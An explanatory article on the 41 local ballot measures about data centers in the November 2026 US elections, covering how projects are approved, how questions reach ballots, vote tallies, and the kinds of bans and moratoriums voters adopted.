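# Local votes to restrict data centers in the November 2026 US elections

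## What is a data center, and how did towns come to vote on them?

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers, the buildings full of computer servers that store data and run artificial intelligence. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, tallied the results for Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks American elections. In 40 of the measures, voters took the restrictive side, which is the answer, yes or no, that limits or opposes data centers. Cities, villages and townships held these votes, and no state held a statewide one. Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, a tracker from the lobbying firm Duane Morris Government Strategies, called the November measures the largest wave of such votes on record. Six places had voted earlier in the year, and all six voted against data centers.

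### Inside the building

A data center usually contains servers in rows of racks, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research body in New York State. The servers' central processing units handle general computing, and graphics processing units do the heavy mathematics that generative AI requires. Fiber-optic cables and switches carry data between the machines and out of the building. The equipment has to run day and night, so operators install large battery systems and backup generators for power cuts. Servers also give off intense heat and need constant cooling. Traditional data centers circulate cold air along the aisles between the racks, while newer AI data centers often pipe chilled liquid directly to the chips.

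The largest data centers, called hyperscale data centers, are warehouse-sized buildings usually meant for one of the biggest technology companies. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, citing the Congressional Research Service, attributes their spread to growing demand for data storage and computing power, particularly for AI. "Hyperscale" has no agreed minimum size. Connecticut Public (2026) put the minimum at 30,000 square feet, about the floor area of a supermarket, which would include many buildings the industry considers modest.

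A town that wants to ban data centers has to define them in law, which is difficult because almost every office has a server somewhere. In New Hampshire, the Town of Canterbury's *2026 Warrant Article 4* (2026) defines a data center as any facility whose primary use is to store, process or transmit digital data centrally, for commercial purposes or for third parties. This covers cryptocurrency mines, cloud computing sites and colocation centers, where several companies rent space for their machines. It excludes servers that a business or institution uses on site only for its own work, as well as computer racks in people's basements. The definition sets no minimum size. Many later measures instead set a threshold based on electricity use.

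### What a megawatt measures

A data center's size is usually measured by how much electricity it draws, in megawatts (MW). A megawatt is a rate of electricity use equal to one million watts, so a building that draws 1 MW all day uses 24 megawatt-hours. An average American home draws a little more than one kilowatt, averaged over a year, so 1 MW is roughly what 800 homes use.

The projects behind the 2026 votes vary widely in power demand. At the lower end is a building planned for Monterey Park, a city in southern California. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* gives it about 218,400 square feet and a peak demand of about 50 MW, which is roughly 230 watts per square foot, or the equivalent of 40,000 homes. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a developer proposed eleven buildings and 800 MW on a former General Motors plant site, according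 to Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures*. The same article puts the four-building campus at Port Washington, Wisconsin, at 3,500 MW, which is 70 times the Monterey Park figure and about as much as 2.8 million homes use. CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* describes a still larger project in Box Elder County, Utah, with 9,000 MW on 40,000 acres. All of these figures come from the plans that neighbors saw, and developers do not always build what they announce.

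### How a project gets approved

A data center needs approval from several bodies, in an order that varies by place. The developer usually begins by securing land, often far more than the buildings will cover. Vantage, the developer at Port Washington, bought more than 1,900 acres and set aside 672 for construction, according to WUWM's *Port Washington voters approve TID referendum* (2026).

Much of the land that developers want is farmland, where local zoning law does not allow industrial buildings, so they ask for a rezoning, a change in the uses the law permits on a piece of land. In 2025, the New York developer Thor Equities proposed a data center on a little over 800 acres in Augusta Township, in Washtenaw County, Michigan. The township's planning commission, which advises the elected board, recommended in May that the board refuse the rezoning. The board voted unanimously in July to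 rezone 522 acres anyway, with conditions, as Planet Detroit (2026) reported. Thor Equities would present a detailed site plan only after the rezoning, according to The Sun Times News (2025). This order is common and causes much of the anger, because a board commits to the land use before residents can see exactly what will be built.

The developer also negotiates for power with the electric utility, which has to work out whether the grid can carry the load, what new lines and substations it would need, and who would pay for them. Elected town officials have little say in this because state regulators oversee most utilities' rates. Some states now require a large-load tariff, which sets special rates and contract terms for very large customers and is meant to keep their costs from falling on everyone else. New Jersey passed a law in July 2026 creating a separate class of large-load customers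 (McGuireWoods, 2026). Data centers there can reduce some of their obligations by paying for energy efficiency programs and storage for the utility's other customers.

Many states exempt data centers from sales tax on their equipment, which can save developers a lot of money because one building may hold billions of dollars' worth of chips. Massachusetts created such an exemption in 2024. To qualify, a project must cost at least $50 million, maintain at least 100 jobs in the state and cover at least 100,000 square feet, according to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts initiative would require local voter approval*. Governor Maura Healey stopped taking applications for the exemption in June 2026. According to McGuireWoods, an Arizona law suspends new data center incentives for three years, and the governors of Illinois and Ohio have also ordered pauses.

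Towns and cities can offer their own incentives. In tax-increment financing, a city draws a boundary around a development site and records the land's value before construction starts. If the land's value later rises, the city spends the property tax on that increase on the project's costs, such as roads and water pipes. The extra tax does not reach the general budget until those costs are paid off. Port Washington approved a $458 million district of this type for the Vantage campus. Cities can also use industrial development bonds. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the city council of Clarksville, Arkansas, authorized up to $50 billion in such bonds for equipment and improvements at one data center, and up to $5 billion more for land. Under the plan, the city leases the project to the company, which makes an agreed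 payment in place of ordinary property taxes.

Finally, the council or board votes on the deal itself, often a development agreement that sets out each side's obligations. On August 19, 2025, Port Washington's council approved its agreement with Vantage for a $15 billion data center campus that OpenAI and Oracle would operate.

Residents who want to stop a project can often petition against measures their local elected officials have passed, but they cannot petition against a land sale or a private contract with a utility. The petitions of 2026 therefore targeted rezonings, local tax deals and development agreements, or proposed new local laws before a developer arrived.

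Residents also had reason to act locally because their states had mostly not acted. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium, a temporary halt on approving or building data centers. According to the government relations firm MultiState, communities across the country were turning to ballot measures as an alternative after that veto. In New Hampshire, a Democratic-led attempt to regulate construction at the state level failed after Republicans amended the bill to restrict towns' oversight instead, Connecticut Public reported. State Senator Debra Altschiller said this left municipalities with "whatever they have in place right now."

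### How a question reaches a local ballot

An initiative is a proposed law that citizens place on the ballot by collecting signatures. In Janesville, residents used one to propose that the city get voters' consent before approving any development costing more than $450 million on the old General Motors land, and the question went on the November ballot. An initiative doesn't require the council to have acted first, so it suits people who want a general rule. Ohio residents tried to pass a statewide initiative, but their petition missed the 2026 ballot.

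In a referendum, voters decide whether to keep or cancel a decision that a local government has already made. Opponents again have to collect signatures, usually against a tight deadline, and if they win, they cancel only that decision. In Clarksville, residents submitted 425 signatures against each of the two bond ordinances, enough to put both on a December 1 ballot. But McCauley pointed out that the question was whether the city should lend its name to the financing, and that residents were not voting directly on whether the data center would go ahead.

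A council can also refer a question to the voters without a petition. In February 2026, the council of Boulder City, Nevada, voted 3 to 1 to ask voters whether data centers should become an approved use in the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area, a stretch of desert. Officials can use a referral to seek public backing for a project they want, or to make a ban harder to undo.

A charter amendment changes a city's charter, which serves as its constitution. Residents or the council may propose one, depending on the state. Opponents of data centers have good reason to prefer an amendment to an ordinary ordinance, because a later council usually cannot repeal part of the charter by itself. Montminy's list of the year's bans and moratoriums includes charter amendments along with ordinary prohibitions. A charter can also hinder petitioners, because it may limit which council decisions the public can challenge.

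An advisory question is not binding, so officials can lawfully ignore the result. The village of Wrightstown, Wisconsin, held an advisory vote in August 2026. NBC 26's *Village of Wrightstown voters say no to data center development* printed the question, a single sentence of more than 50 words. It asked whether the village should support or take part in utility service, public facilities or other infrastructure for a large data center "within or affecting the Village."

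Residents initiated most of the local ballot measures on data centers. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, counted 38 measures for the year as of September 21. Of these, 31 qualified through citizens' petitions, and local governing bodies referred the other seven. Nine of the 38 were advisory.

News reports often use "initiative" and "referendum" loosely. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) is about an initiative, and *Augusta Township voters overturn Data Center rezoning* (Meerschaert, 2026) calls the township's referendum a ballot initiative. The meaning of a yes vote also varies, since a yes restricted data centers in Janesville but would have let one proceed in Augusta Township.

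### The six votes before November

| Date (2026) | Place | Question | Votes for and against the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 10 | Canterbury, New Hampshire | Ban in every zone | Approved |
| April 7 | Port Washington, Wisconsin | Voter approval for large tax-increment districts | 2,710 to 1,371 (66%) |
| June 2 | Monterey Park, California | Citywide ban | 10,321 to 1,362 (88%) |
| August 4 | Augusta Township, Michigan | Keep or cancel a rezoning | 2,314 to 269 (90%) |
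| August 11 | Wrightstown, Wisconsin | Advisory question on supporting a large data center | 1,033 to 151 (87%) |
| September 8 | Nottingham, New Hampshire | 12-month moratorium | 1,335 to 143 (90%) |

Canterbury voted first, adopting a ban although there was no dispute over a particular data center. Its planning board said it wrote the ban "proactively," out of concern for the local environment. Two members opposed sending it to the voters. One of them, vice-chair Rich Marcou, told NHPR (2026), the state's public radio network, "I just don't think that they're coming here." There was some support for his view, since New Hampshire then had ten data centers, the third fewest of any state.

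Four weeks later, Port Washington's vote drew national attention. A group called Great Lakes Neighbors United had gathered more than 1,000 signatures after the city approved the $458 million tax district, according to Civic Media's *Data Center Backlash* (2026), and nearly 51% of registered voters turned out. Under the new rule, the city needs voters' approval for any tax-increment district with a starting value of $10 million or more, or with project costs above $10 million. The rule does not mention data centers and applies equally to large housing or factory projects. It came too late to affect the Vantage campus, as Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* made clear. Business groups sued over the measure before the vote. "We are not against development," said Carri Prom, one of the organizers. The vote was the closest of the five with available figures, perhaps because it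 concerned public money in general.

Katzenberger and Route Fifty both described the Port Washington vote as the first of its kind in the nation. It was the first vote on incentives, but the second vote to restrict data centers, after Canterbury's. The mistake is understandable, because Ballotpedia also missed Canterbury's vote for a while. Byrne's September article counted only four early votes and did not include New Hampshire in its list of states.

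Monterey Park went much further than Port Washington. The 50 MW building there had drawn opposition through 2024 and 2025 over its electricity and water use, although project documents estimated that it would bring the city about $5 million a year in tax revenue. The developer eventually withdrew. By then city officials had turned against data centers in general, and on March 4 the council voted unanimously to put a permanent ban, Measure NDC, on the June ballot. The council could have tried to pass restrictions by itself, but the popular vote made the ban harder to undo. The ban is now part of the city's General Plan, which governs land use, and only voters can remove it at a future election. Monterey Park is also by far the largest of the six places, and its residents cast more than half of all the votes in the table.

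The Augusta Township residents who circulated the petition worried about electricity rates, grid reliability, noise and air pollution. Washtenaw County's *UnOfficial Election Results* (2026) show 2,314 votes to cancel the rezoning and 269 to keep it, on a turnout of 44%. The 522 acres made up nearly two-thirds of the planned campus. The vote did not affect the rest, which was zoned for industry before Thor Equities arrived. Opponents also began a recall campaign to remove the board members from office before their terms ended, which required 934 signatures against each member.

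People in Augusta Township knew how to use a referendum because they had done it before. In February 2024 they overturned the board's rezoning of 33 acres of farmland for apartments, with almost 71% against, according to WEMU's *Augusta Township voters reject rezoning measure* (2024). This is worth keeping in mind when reading the 2026 results. Some part of the vote against data centers is a vote against building on farmland, and would have been there whatever the building was for. But 90% is a good deal more than 71%, and turnout in 2024 was only a little over 20%. (The two questions shared the ballot with different elections, so the turnout figures make a rough comparison at best.)

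In May, Wrightstown's board approved the wording of its advisory ballot question, and executives from Cloverleaf, a data center developer, came to a public meeting to answer residents' questions. Many voters told NBC 26 that the ballot question was their main reason for voting in the August primary. The result has no legal force, but one voter, Jason Stun, hoped the elected board would take it seriously. "Otherwise we'll have to make some changes at the village board," he said.

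Nottingham approved a moratorium on data centers in September, after the developer who had proposed one there had already withdrawn. Tom Moulton, a local businessman, made the proposal in the spring, and *How a data center proposal ignited opposition in Nottingham and surrounding communities* (Rains, 2026) describes what followed. Within little more than a week, an online petition had thousands of signatures and protesters were painting signs. On May 27, Moulton, who said the response had surprised him, told the town through a lawyer that he would withdraw. The moratorium was a precaution against future proposals. It gives the town a year to study data centers and possibly write a permanent ban into its zoning, according to Connecticut Public's *Nottingham voters overwhelmingly approve moratorium on data centers* (2026).

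Leaving out Canterbury, about 17,700 people voted for the restrictive side in these contests and about 3,300 against it, or 84% to 16%. These towns were not typical of the country, because in nearly all of them a developer had recently presented a plan, and in three of them residents had organized a petition or a protest before the vote.

### Petitions that never reached a vote

The list of votes leaves out places where opponents tried and failed to get a question on the ballot. The April 2026 version of Ballotpedia's page on the year's measures lists several of these attempts, which failed for different reasons.

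In Independence, Missouri, opponents of a data center filed a petition on March 3 for a referendum on an ordinance that granted it tax incentives. Two days later, the city replied that its charter did not permit a referendum on that subject, and that even approving the petition for circulation would violate the charter. The petitioners sued the city clerk, but on March 25 Judge Jennifer Phillips ruled that the ordinance was not open to referendum.

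In Joplin, also in Missouri, petitioners tried to reverse the annexation and rezoning of part of a property called Wildwood Ranch, but they submitted only about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed.

A group in Marana, Arizona, collected about as many signatures as the one in Joplin, opposing the rezoning of land for a 600-acre campus. The town clerk found the signatures invalid because the petition sheets did not include the legal descriptions of the properties. Arizonans for Responsible Development, which had submitted the petitions, then asked to withdraw them, but the clerk refused. A residents' group sued because the town had rejected the petitions, and a company called Fremont Peak Properties sued because the town would not let them be withdrawn. Montminy's list of places with a vote in 2026 includes no Arizona towns.

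Mason, Michigan, had passed an ordinance to regulate data centers, and residents who thought it too weak submitted 700 signatures to overturn it. On March 16 the council repealed the ordinance by 4 votes to 2, which gave the petitioners what they had formally asked for and left nothing to vote on. Mayor Russell Whipple explained that the petition would otherwise have suspended the ordinance until the election, and "we wouldn't be able to do anything for the next five months." The repeal left Mason with no data center ordinance, but the council could pass a new one, or even the same one again, at its next meeting.

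Collecting enough signatures does not guarantee a vote either. In Frederick County, Maryland, opponents of a rezoning for data centers needed 15,611 signatures, and election officials accepted 21,029. The County Council then had to choose whether to put the rezoning on the November ballot or hold a special election. But Montminy's list includes no votes in Maryland or in Utah, where residents of Box Elder County were collecting signatures against the 9-gigawatt project in May.

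Sometimes a court settles the matter before residents can vote on it. In Saline Township, in the same Michigan county as Augusta Township, a $7 billion AI data center is allowed under a consent judgment, a lawsuit settlement that a judge has made binding. On January 14, 2026, the township board rezoned more than 500 acres from farming to industry, as the court had ordered. ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* (2026) reported that the board reversed itself two weeks later and kept the farm zoning. This left residents who had hoped to overturn the rezoning by referendum with nothing to vote on. The township's attorney, David Landry, said the reversal would not affect the project, which could go ahead under the judgment even though the land is still zoned for farming.

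## How many measures were there, and how did people vote?

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures on November 3. Illinois had seven, Maine four and Kansas three, and California, Florida, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin had one each. Going by Montminy's list, 38 places voted. There were fewer places than measures because Wilmington, Ohio, had four measures, one for each parcel of land in a rezoning for a proposed $6 billion data center.

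The figures below come from Bonatesta's breakdown for Ballotpedia. Restrictive measures proposed to limit data centers or make a statement against them, and favorable measures proposed to allow or support them.

| State | Measures | Restrictive measures approved | Favorable measures defeated | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 21 | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| Illinois | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Maine | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
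| Kansas | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| California | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Florida | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nevada | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New Jersey | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wisconsin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| North Dakota | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 27 | 13 | 9 |

The town of Harwood, North Dakota, was the only place where voters defeated a restrictive measure, which is why the state has zeros in both middle columns.

### Yes votes and no votes

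Voters sided against data centers on 40 of the 41 measures. They passed 27 of the 28 that would restrict data centers and rejected all 13 that asked them to allow or support data centers, so 27 measures passed and 14 failed. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quoted a CNBC report that incorrectly said all 41 "would place restrictions on the construction of data centers."

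Voters mostly chose the answer that limited data centers, whether that was yes or no, and the mix of wordings helps show that they meant to. Voters who are unsure about a ballot question tend to vote no, so caution alone could explain a long run of defeats for pro-data-center questions. But it would not explain the results for the 28 restrictive measures, which needed a yes to pass. Voters approved 27 of them.

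Nine of the 41 measures were advisory: all seven in Illinois, the only one in New Jersey, and one in Ohio. The other 32 were binding, and the restrictive side won 31 of them. Twenty-five of those created a new restriction: five full bans, twelve partial bans, three six-month moratoriums, and five other rules on matters such as zoning and voter approval.

In the remaining six measures, voters rejected a change that would have helped a data center. Four were the Wilmington rezonings. Voters in Boulder City, Nevada, voted against adding data centers to the approved uses for the stretch of desert their council had asked about. Voters in Ashville, Ohio, rejected a term summary that would have guided the village's negotiations with the data center company EdgeConneX. Rejecting a change can stop a project as surely as a ban can, but it sets no new rule for later developers.

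The 40 wins produced 25 new binding restrictions, but some accounts implied there were more. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, wrote that everywhere except Harwood, voters "either banned data center construction or halted the development of all planned facilities." But the vote in Joliet, Illinois, was advisory, and the three Maine moratoriums last only six months.

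Sources differ even on the number of bans. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) listed outright bans in five Ohio communities: Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua. Bonatesta counted three full bans in the state. Ballotpedia classifies a ban with narrow exceptions as partial, which probably explains the difference.

### Why the published totals differ

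News reports that week gave at least four totals: 33, "nearly 40," 41 and 45. The totals differed partly because local measures are hard to find. In April, Ballotpedia knew of only five for the whole year. By September 21, Byrne had counted 34 for the November ballot. Ballotpedia added seven after that, four in Maine and one each in Ohio, New Jersey and North Dakota.

The other three totals come from Redbud Consulting (2026), a polling and data firm that ran a website also called *Data Centers on the Ballot*. On election night, the site collected results from county election pages every few minutes, and staff entered results by hand for places that post only scans. Maine's towns had to be checked one at a time because the state's Secretary of State does not report local questions. That may also be why Ballotpedia found the Maine measures so late.

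Whalen (2026), in *Voters across the country reject data centers*, a report for the news service Stateline, took the figure of 33 from Redbud's site late on Tuesday evening. It counted the contests that the restrictive side had won or was leading, and roughly a dozen communities had not yet announced any totals. Mahoney linked to the same site the next day for "nearly 40." By the end of the week, Rogelberg (2026), in the Fortune article *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, gave 45 and credited Redbud.

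The gap between 41 and 45 is harder to explain, because Redbud's rules should produce the shorter list. Redbud includes a measure when the question itself is about data centers. The types it lists are bans and megawatt caps, zoning referendums on data center sites, agreements with developers, advisory questions, and voter-approval rules written to stop a data center. Ballotpedia's practice looks at least as broad. For example, it counts Port Washington's vote on tax districts, though that measure doesn't mention data centers.

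There are two likely reasons why it doesn't. Redbud drew on county election offices and local reporting as well as Ballotpedia's list, so it may have found a few measures that Ballotpedia missed. Alternatively, the 45 may include measures from earlier in 2026, which Redbud's site displays next to the November ones but leaves out of its November count. Ballotpedia's September list had four such measures, which would bring 41 to 45. The second explanation is a guess, and Whalen's figures (33 and about a dozen more) fit the first equally well.

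Ballotpedia and Redbud disagree only about the total. Both report one exception, Harwood. Ballotpedia's total of 41 is safer to use, because Bonatesta's breakdown by state and type matches the places on Montminy's list one for one.

### Margins, turnout and population

Mahoney also reported that 77% of voters had rejected data center development. This is a pooled share, the total votes for the restrictive side in all contests divided by all votes cast, so a city of 150,000 people counts for much more than a village. The alternative is to take the median of the contests' restrictive percentages, which gives each contest equal weight. Redbud calls the median the "typical share" and keeps it separate from the pooled figure.

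The median result and the pooled share, which counts all the votes together, can differ by several points. In the five votes before November with available figures, the restrictive side got 66%, 87%, 88%, 90% and 90%. The median is 88%, but the pooled share is 84% because Port Washington, where the restrictive side got 66%, cast about a fifth of all the votes. The median would still be 88% if Port Washington's figure had been 51%. The pooled share is better for describing how many people took each side, and the median is better for describing the result in a typical town.

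Mahoney published the 77% on November 4, when some places were still counting, so the final figure may differ slightly. The 77% also counts some people more than once, since a Wilmington resident could vote on all four rezonings. Redbud's and Montminy's November results are from before election officials formally confirmed the count. Late ballots do not seem to have affected the outcomes much. On November 15, McCauley reported that the restrictive side had won 46 of the year's 47 contests, the same as in the first week.

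The November share was still very high, but lower than the 84% from earlier in the year. One possible reason is that the November ballot also included races for Congress, which drew people who would not have turned out just to vote on a zoning question. Several of the earlier contests were small local elections in which the data center question was the main issue.

The 38 places that these votes affect had roughly 775,000 residents in the 2020 census, a little over 0.2% of the country's population. The figures for the smaller townships are the least exact, but they hardly change the total. Joliet is the largest place, with about 150,000 people. Alhambra in California, Bloomington in Illinois and Janesville in Wisconsin have about 227,000 combined, so these four cities make up almost half of the total. The 18 places in Ohio have only about 200,000 combined.

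Counting residents instead of measures also gives more weight to the advisory votes. Illinois had seven of the 41 measures but about 40% of the residents of the places that voted, and all of its votes were advisory. Well under half a million people live under a new binding restriction.

Like the towns that voted earlier in the year, these places were not typical of the country, so the 77% is a poor estimate of how the whole country would vote. Still, polls also suggest that data centers are unpopular. Trapnell cites an October survey by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction. Whalen cites a national poll by the University of Massachusetts Amherst in which only 11% said they would support an AI data center in their own community.

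### The exception in Harwood

Harwood is a town ten miles from Fargo, North Dakota. Rogelberg puts its population at about 940, and Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) puts it at about 819. The restrictive side lost there by 325 votes to 105, or 76% to 24%, nearly the reverse of the national result. Turnout was high, with 430 ballots equal to about half the town's total population, including children.

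The dispute began with Polaris Forge 2, a data center developed by the Texas company Applied Digital. Oracle is to use its computers. The town's mayor, Blake Hankey, and the mayor of Fargo at the time both signed nondisclosure agreements with Applied Digital in July 2025. Residents heard about the project in August. In September the city council rezoned 320 acres from farming to light industry, and construction started the same month. The campus has two buildings and a planned demand of 280 MW, roughly what 224,000 homes use. Applied Digital expected it to be fully running in 2027 and might later expand the site to 900 acres.

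Michael Swartz, a software developer who had lived in Harwood for nearly 20 years, was worried about noise, particularly because an elementary school is about a mile from the site. He went to a council meeting but, by his account, did not get to speak. He and other residents then formed a group called Voices of Harwood. By January 2026 they had drafted an amendment to the city's charter, which they considered stronger than an ordinance.

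According to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, the amendment set four conditions for approving large developments rather than banning them. An independent professional would review the technical information, the public would get access to more of the documents, and the city would hold at least one public hearing and issue written findings backed by "substantial" evidence. The rules covered data centers and other large industrial projects, but not the campus that Applied Digital was already building.

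The usual headline, that Harwood voted in favor of data centers, is rather misleading, because residents who disliked the Applied Digital campus could not stop it by voting yes, and residents with no opinion about data centers might have voted no to protect another business.

Hankey, who opposed the amendment, gave this kind of explanation, saying that it could have affected other companies wanting to build in the city and that its requirements "would have been financially burdensome to a city our size." Voices of Harwood blamed the campaign against it, in which the regional Chamber of Commerce had joined a coalition of residents to pay for mailers urging a no vote. Swartz also said that someone had rewritten the ballot summary to make the proposal sound more burdensome. If he had known only the summary, he told the Minot Daily News, "I probably would have never voted 'yes' myself."

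Both accounts are plausible, and both come from people with a stake in the matter. Hankey's point about cost has some force in a town of fewer than a thousand people, which presumably has few staff to run reviews and write up findings. For the amendment to pass, 111 of the 325 no voters, about a third, would have had to switch sides, which is a lot to attribute to mailers and an unflattering summary.

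Another reason, Greenwood suggests, is that Harwood's voters faced a very different choice from voters considering a ban or a moratorium. That cannot be the whole explanation, because voters in Grove City, Ohio, and in Janesville approved measures that also stopped short of a ban and set extra steps for large developments. But the Janesville data center was still only a proposal, while Harwood's was already under construction. Opponents in Harwood had already failed to stop the project, which was their main concern, and the amendment could only give them a better process for future ones.

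Matt Gardner, who heads the North Dakota League of Cities, took a more positive view, calling the vote an example of local decision-making working as it should. Nick Phillips, an executive at Applied Digital, told Fortune that the company holds town halls, public forums and one-on-one meetings well beyond what the law requires. Swartz's wife, Amanda, remembered it differently and said, "People deserve a say in projects of this scope."

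### The December votes

On December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, again broke the pattern by upholding both of the ordinances that opponents had petitioned against (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The city can now issue up to $55 billion in industrial development bonds for a data center owned by Serverfarm, more than eight times the $6.6 billion that Platt gives as the project's cost.

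Including these two measures, the restrictive side had won 46 of the 49 contests decided in 2026, or 94%. All three losses came in towns where a data center was already under construction and the vote could not directly stop it. The restrictive side's narrowest win among the early votes was in Port Washington, where the measure also could not affect the Vantage campus. Three towns are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that people are more willing to vote against a data center when they can still prevent it.

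Two more votes were due later in December. Hollis, Maine, was to decide on December 8 whether to halt new and expanded data centers for 180 days. On November 4, the day after the national vote, the town's select board lowered the moratorium's minimum size from 25,000 square feet to 2,500, about the size of a large house. Because Hollis joined the list late, Montminy and Bonatesta counted three December measures and McCauley counted four.

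The other vote was in Mandan, North Dakota, on December 15. More than 700 residents had signed a petition for a ban on data centers that draw 25 MW or more, according to Bismarck Source's *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban* (2026). The limit also applies to the combined demand of several data centers. The petitioners were responding to a $3.4 billion project from the developer Stark Power. Unlike the campus in Harwood, the project still needed the city's approval, and construction had not begun.

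## What kinds of restriction did voters approve?

The 27 restrictive measures that passed on November 3 range from permanent bans to statements of opinion. Bonatesta classifies them as five full bans, twelve partial bans, three six-month moratoriums, two zoning measures, two requirements for voter approval, one rule on financial guarantees and two advisory statements of opposition. A measure's details often matter more than its class. Grove City, Ohio, for example, has no ban but now requires a public vote on any data center above 20 MW, while most of Ohio's partial bans begin at 25 MW.

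### Full bans

A full ban prohibits building data centers anywhere in a city. The planning or building office enforces it by rejecting applications. The law's definition of a data center determines what remains legal. Canterbury's definition, for example, still allows businesses to run servers on site for their own work.

Three of the five full bans are in Ohio, and California and Florida have one each. The California ban is in Alhambra, a city of about 83,000 people that borders Monterey Park, which passed a separate ban in June. Under California's Elections Code, a city council cannot repeal or amend an ordinance that voters have adopted unless the ordinance allows it, so ending Alhambra's ban would most likely take another election.

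Trapnell describes the Florida measure as a prohibition on new facilities. A ban of this kind does not close a data center that is already running. Zoning law usually treats a building that was legal when it opened as a "nonconforming use," which can continue but often cannot expand.

A full ban on data centers can also end related projects, as it seems to have done in Upper Sandusky, a small city in northwest Ohio. In June 2026, Smartland Energy proposed a 150 MW natural gas plant on 46 acres. It planned to sell the power directly to a data center that another company would build and run on an adjacent 100 acres. Nearly 77% of voters approved a charter amendment banning data centers within the city limits, according to The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026). The ban presumably leaves Smartland free to seek approval for the plant alone, but its plan depended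 on having a customer next door. Two days after the vote, Smartland thanked the community on Facebook and seemed to accept that the project had no future there.

### Partial bans

Some of the laws that Ballotpedia classes as partial bans prohibit all data centers with a few narrow exceptions, while others prohibit only large ones. Voters approved eight partial bans in Ohio, three in Kansas and one in Maine.

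Kansas had only three measures on the ballot, and none of them bans data centers altogether. Developers there can still build data centers that fit an exception or stay under a size limit. A small facility serving local businesses might qualify, but a hyperscale campus almost certainly would not. Maine's partial ban differs from the state's three moratoriums mainly in having no set end date.

The usual restriction in Ohio is a limit of 25 MW, half of what the data center planned for Monterey Park would have drawn at its peak. The VW Independent counted nine communities, from Conneaut in the northeast to Trenton in the southwest, that adopted versions of text written for a proposed statewide ban. Bonatesta counted eight partial bans in Ohio, so Ballotpedia presumably treats one of the nine as a full ban.

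A petition in Johnstown, Ohio, suggests how that could happen. As The Reporting Project's *Petition to ban large scale data centers in Johnstown has enough signatures* describes it, the proposed charter section would prohibit various types of data centers, and also any whose combined monthly demand exceeds 25 MW. A law written that way could be a complete ban for some types of data center and a size limit for the rest, and two careful readers might classify it differently. (Johnstown's petition came in so late that it was likely to miss the November ballot.)

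Trenton had two data center projects when its voters approved, by 80% to 20%, a partial ban called Issue 17 that limits new data centers to 25 MW. *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (Nissley, 2026) reports that the result blocks a plan for the city to annex 600 acres for an Amazon data center. It is less clear whether the limit, which applies to new data centers, affects a second facility that Prologis had already begun building. The day after the vote, *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts* (Knobel, 2026) still described this as an open question.

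The annexation plan also shows that a city's ban applies only within its boundaries. Land that Trenton never annexes stays under the surrounding township's rules, so a developer who loses in the city can look just across the boundary. But *Saint Clair Township moves to block data centers* (Shakur, 2026) reports that on November 10, two zoning boards moved to stop a large data center campus in St. Clair Township, next to Trenton.

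Trenton's limit is part of the city charter, so removing it would take another vote. Under Ohio's constitution, two-thirds of a city council can put a charter amendment on the ballot, and so can residents with enough signatures. Trenton's officials resisted the residents' petition, arguing before the Ohio Supreme Court that the city's charter could require more signatures than the constitution does. The court disagreed and ruled that once a petition has enough signatures, the council has a "mandatory constitutional duty" to send it to the board of elections immediately, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*. The ruling helped opponents of data centers in 2026, and it would also help anyone who later petitioned to lift the limit.

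### Maine's six-month moratoriums

Three Maine towns approved six-month moratoriums, during which town officials may not process or issue permits for covered data centers. Developers can still buy land, commission designs and negotiate with the electric utility, none of which needs the town's permission.

Maine law limits a local moratorium to 180 days and lets a town adopt one only to protect overburdened public facilities or because its existing rules cannot prevent serious harm from development. New Hampshire has different rules, so Nottingham's moratorium could last a full year.

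A Maine town's moratorium expires unless the town extends it. A moratorium that took effect on election day would expire at the beginning of May 2027. The town can extend it for another 180 days if it finds that the original problem still exists and that the town is making reasonable progress toward solving it. In places governed by a town meeting, the select board can grant the extension after a public hearing, without another vote by residents.

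The requirement to show progress makes a moratorium a poor substitute for a ban. It gives local governments time to write permanent rules, which could be strict or lenient. Even six months can matter for a project that takes years, because the early decisions can happen very fast. In Harwood, construction began a month after residents heard about the campus, and a moratorium would at least have prevented such a quick start.

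### Zoning in Adams County, Ohio

Two measures in Adams County, on Ohio's southern border, brought zoning to unincorporated areas, the parts of a county outside any city or village. Neither mentioned a size limit or a prohibition. In an unzoned area, a developer who owns suitable land does not need to ask for a rezoning. Under the new rules, a data center can go only on land zoned for a compatible use.

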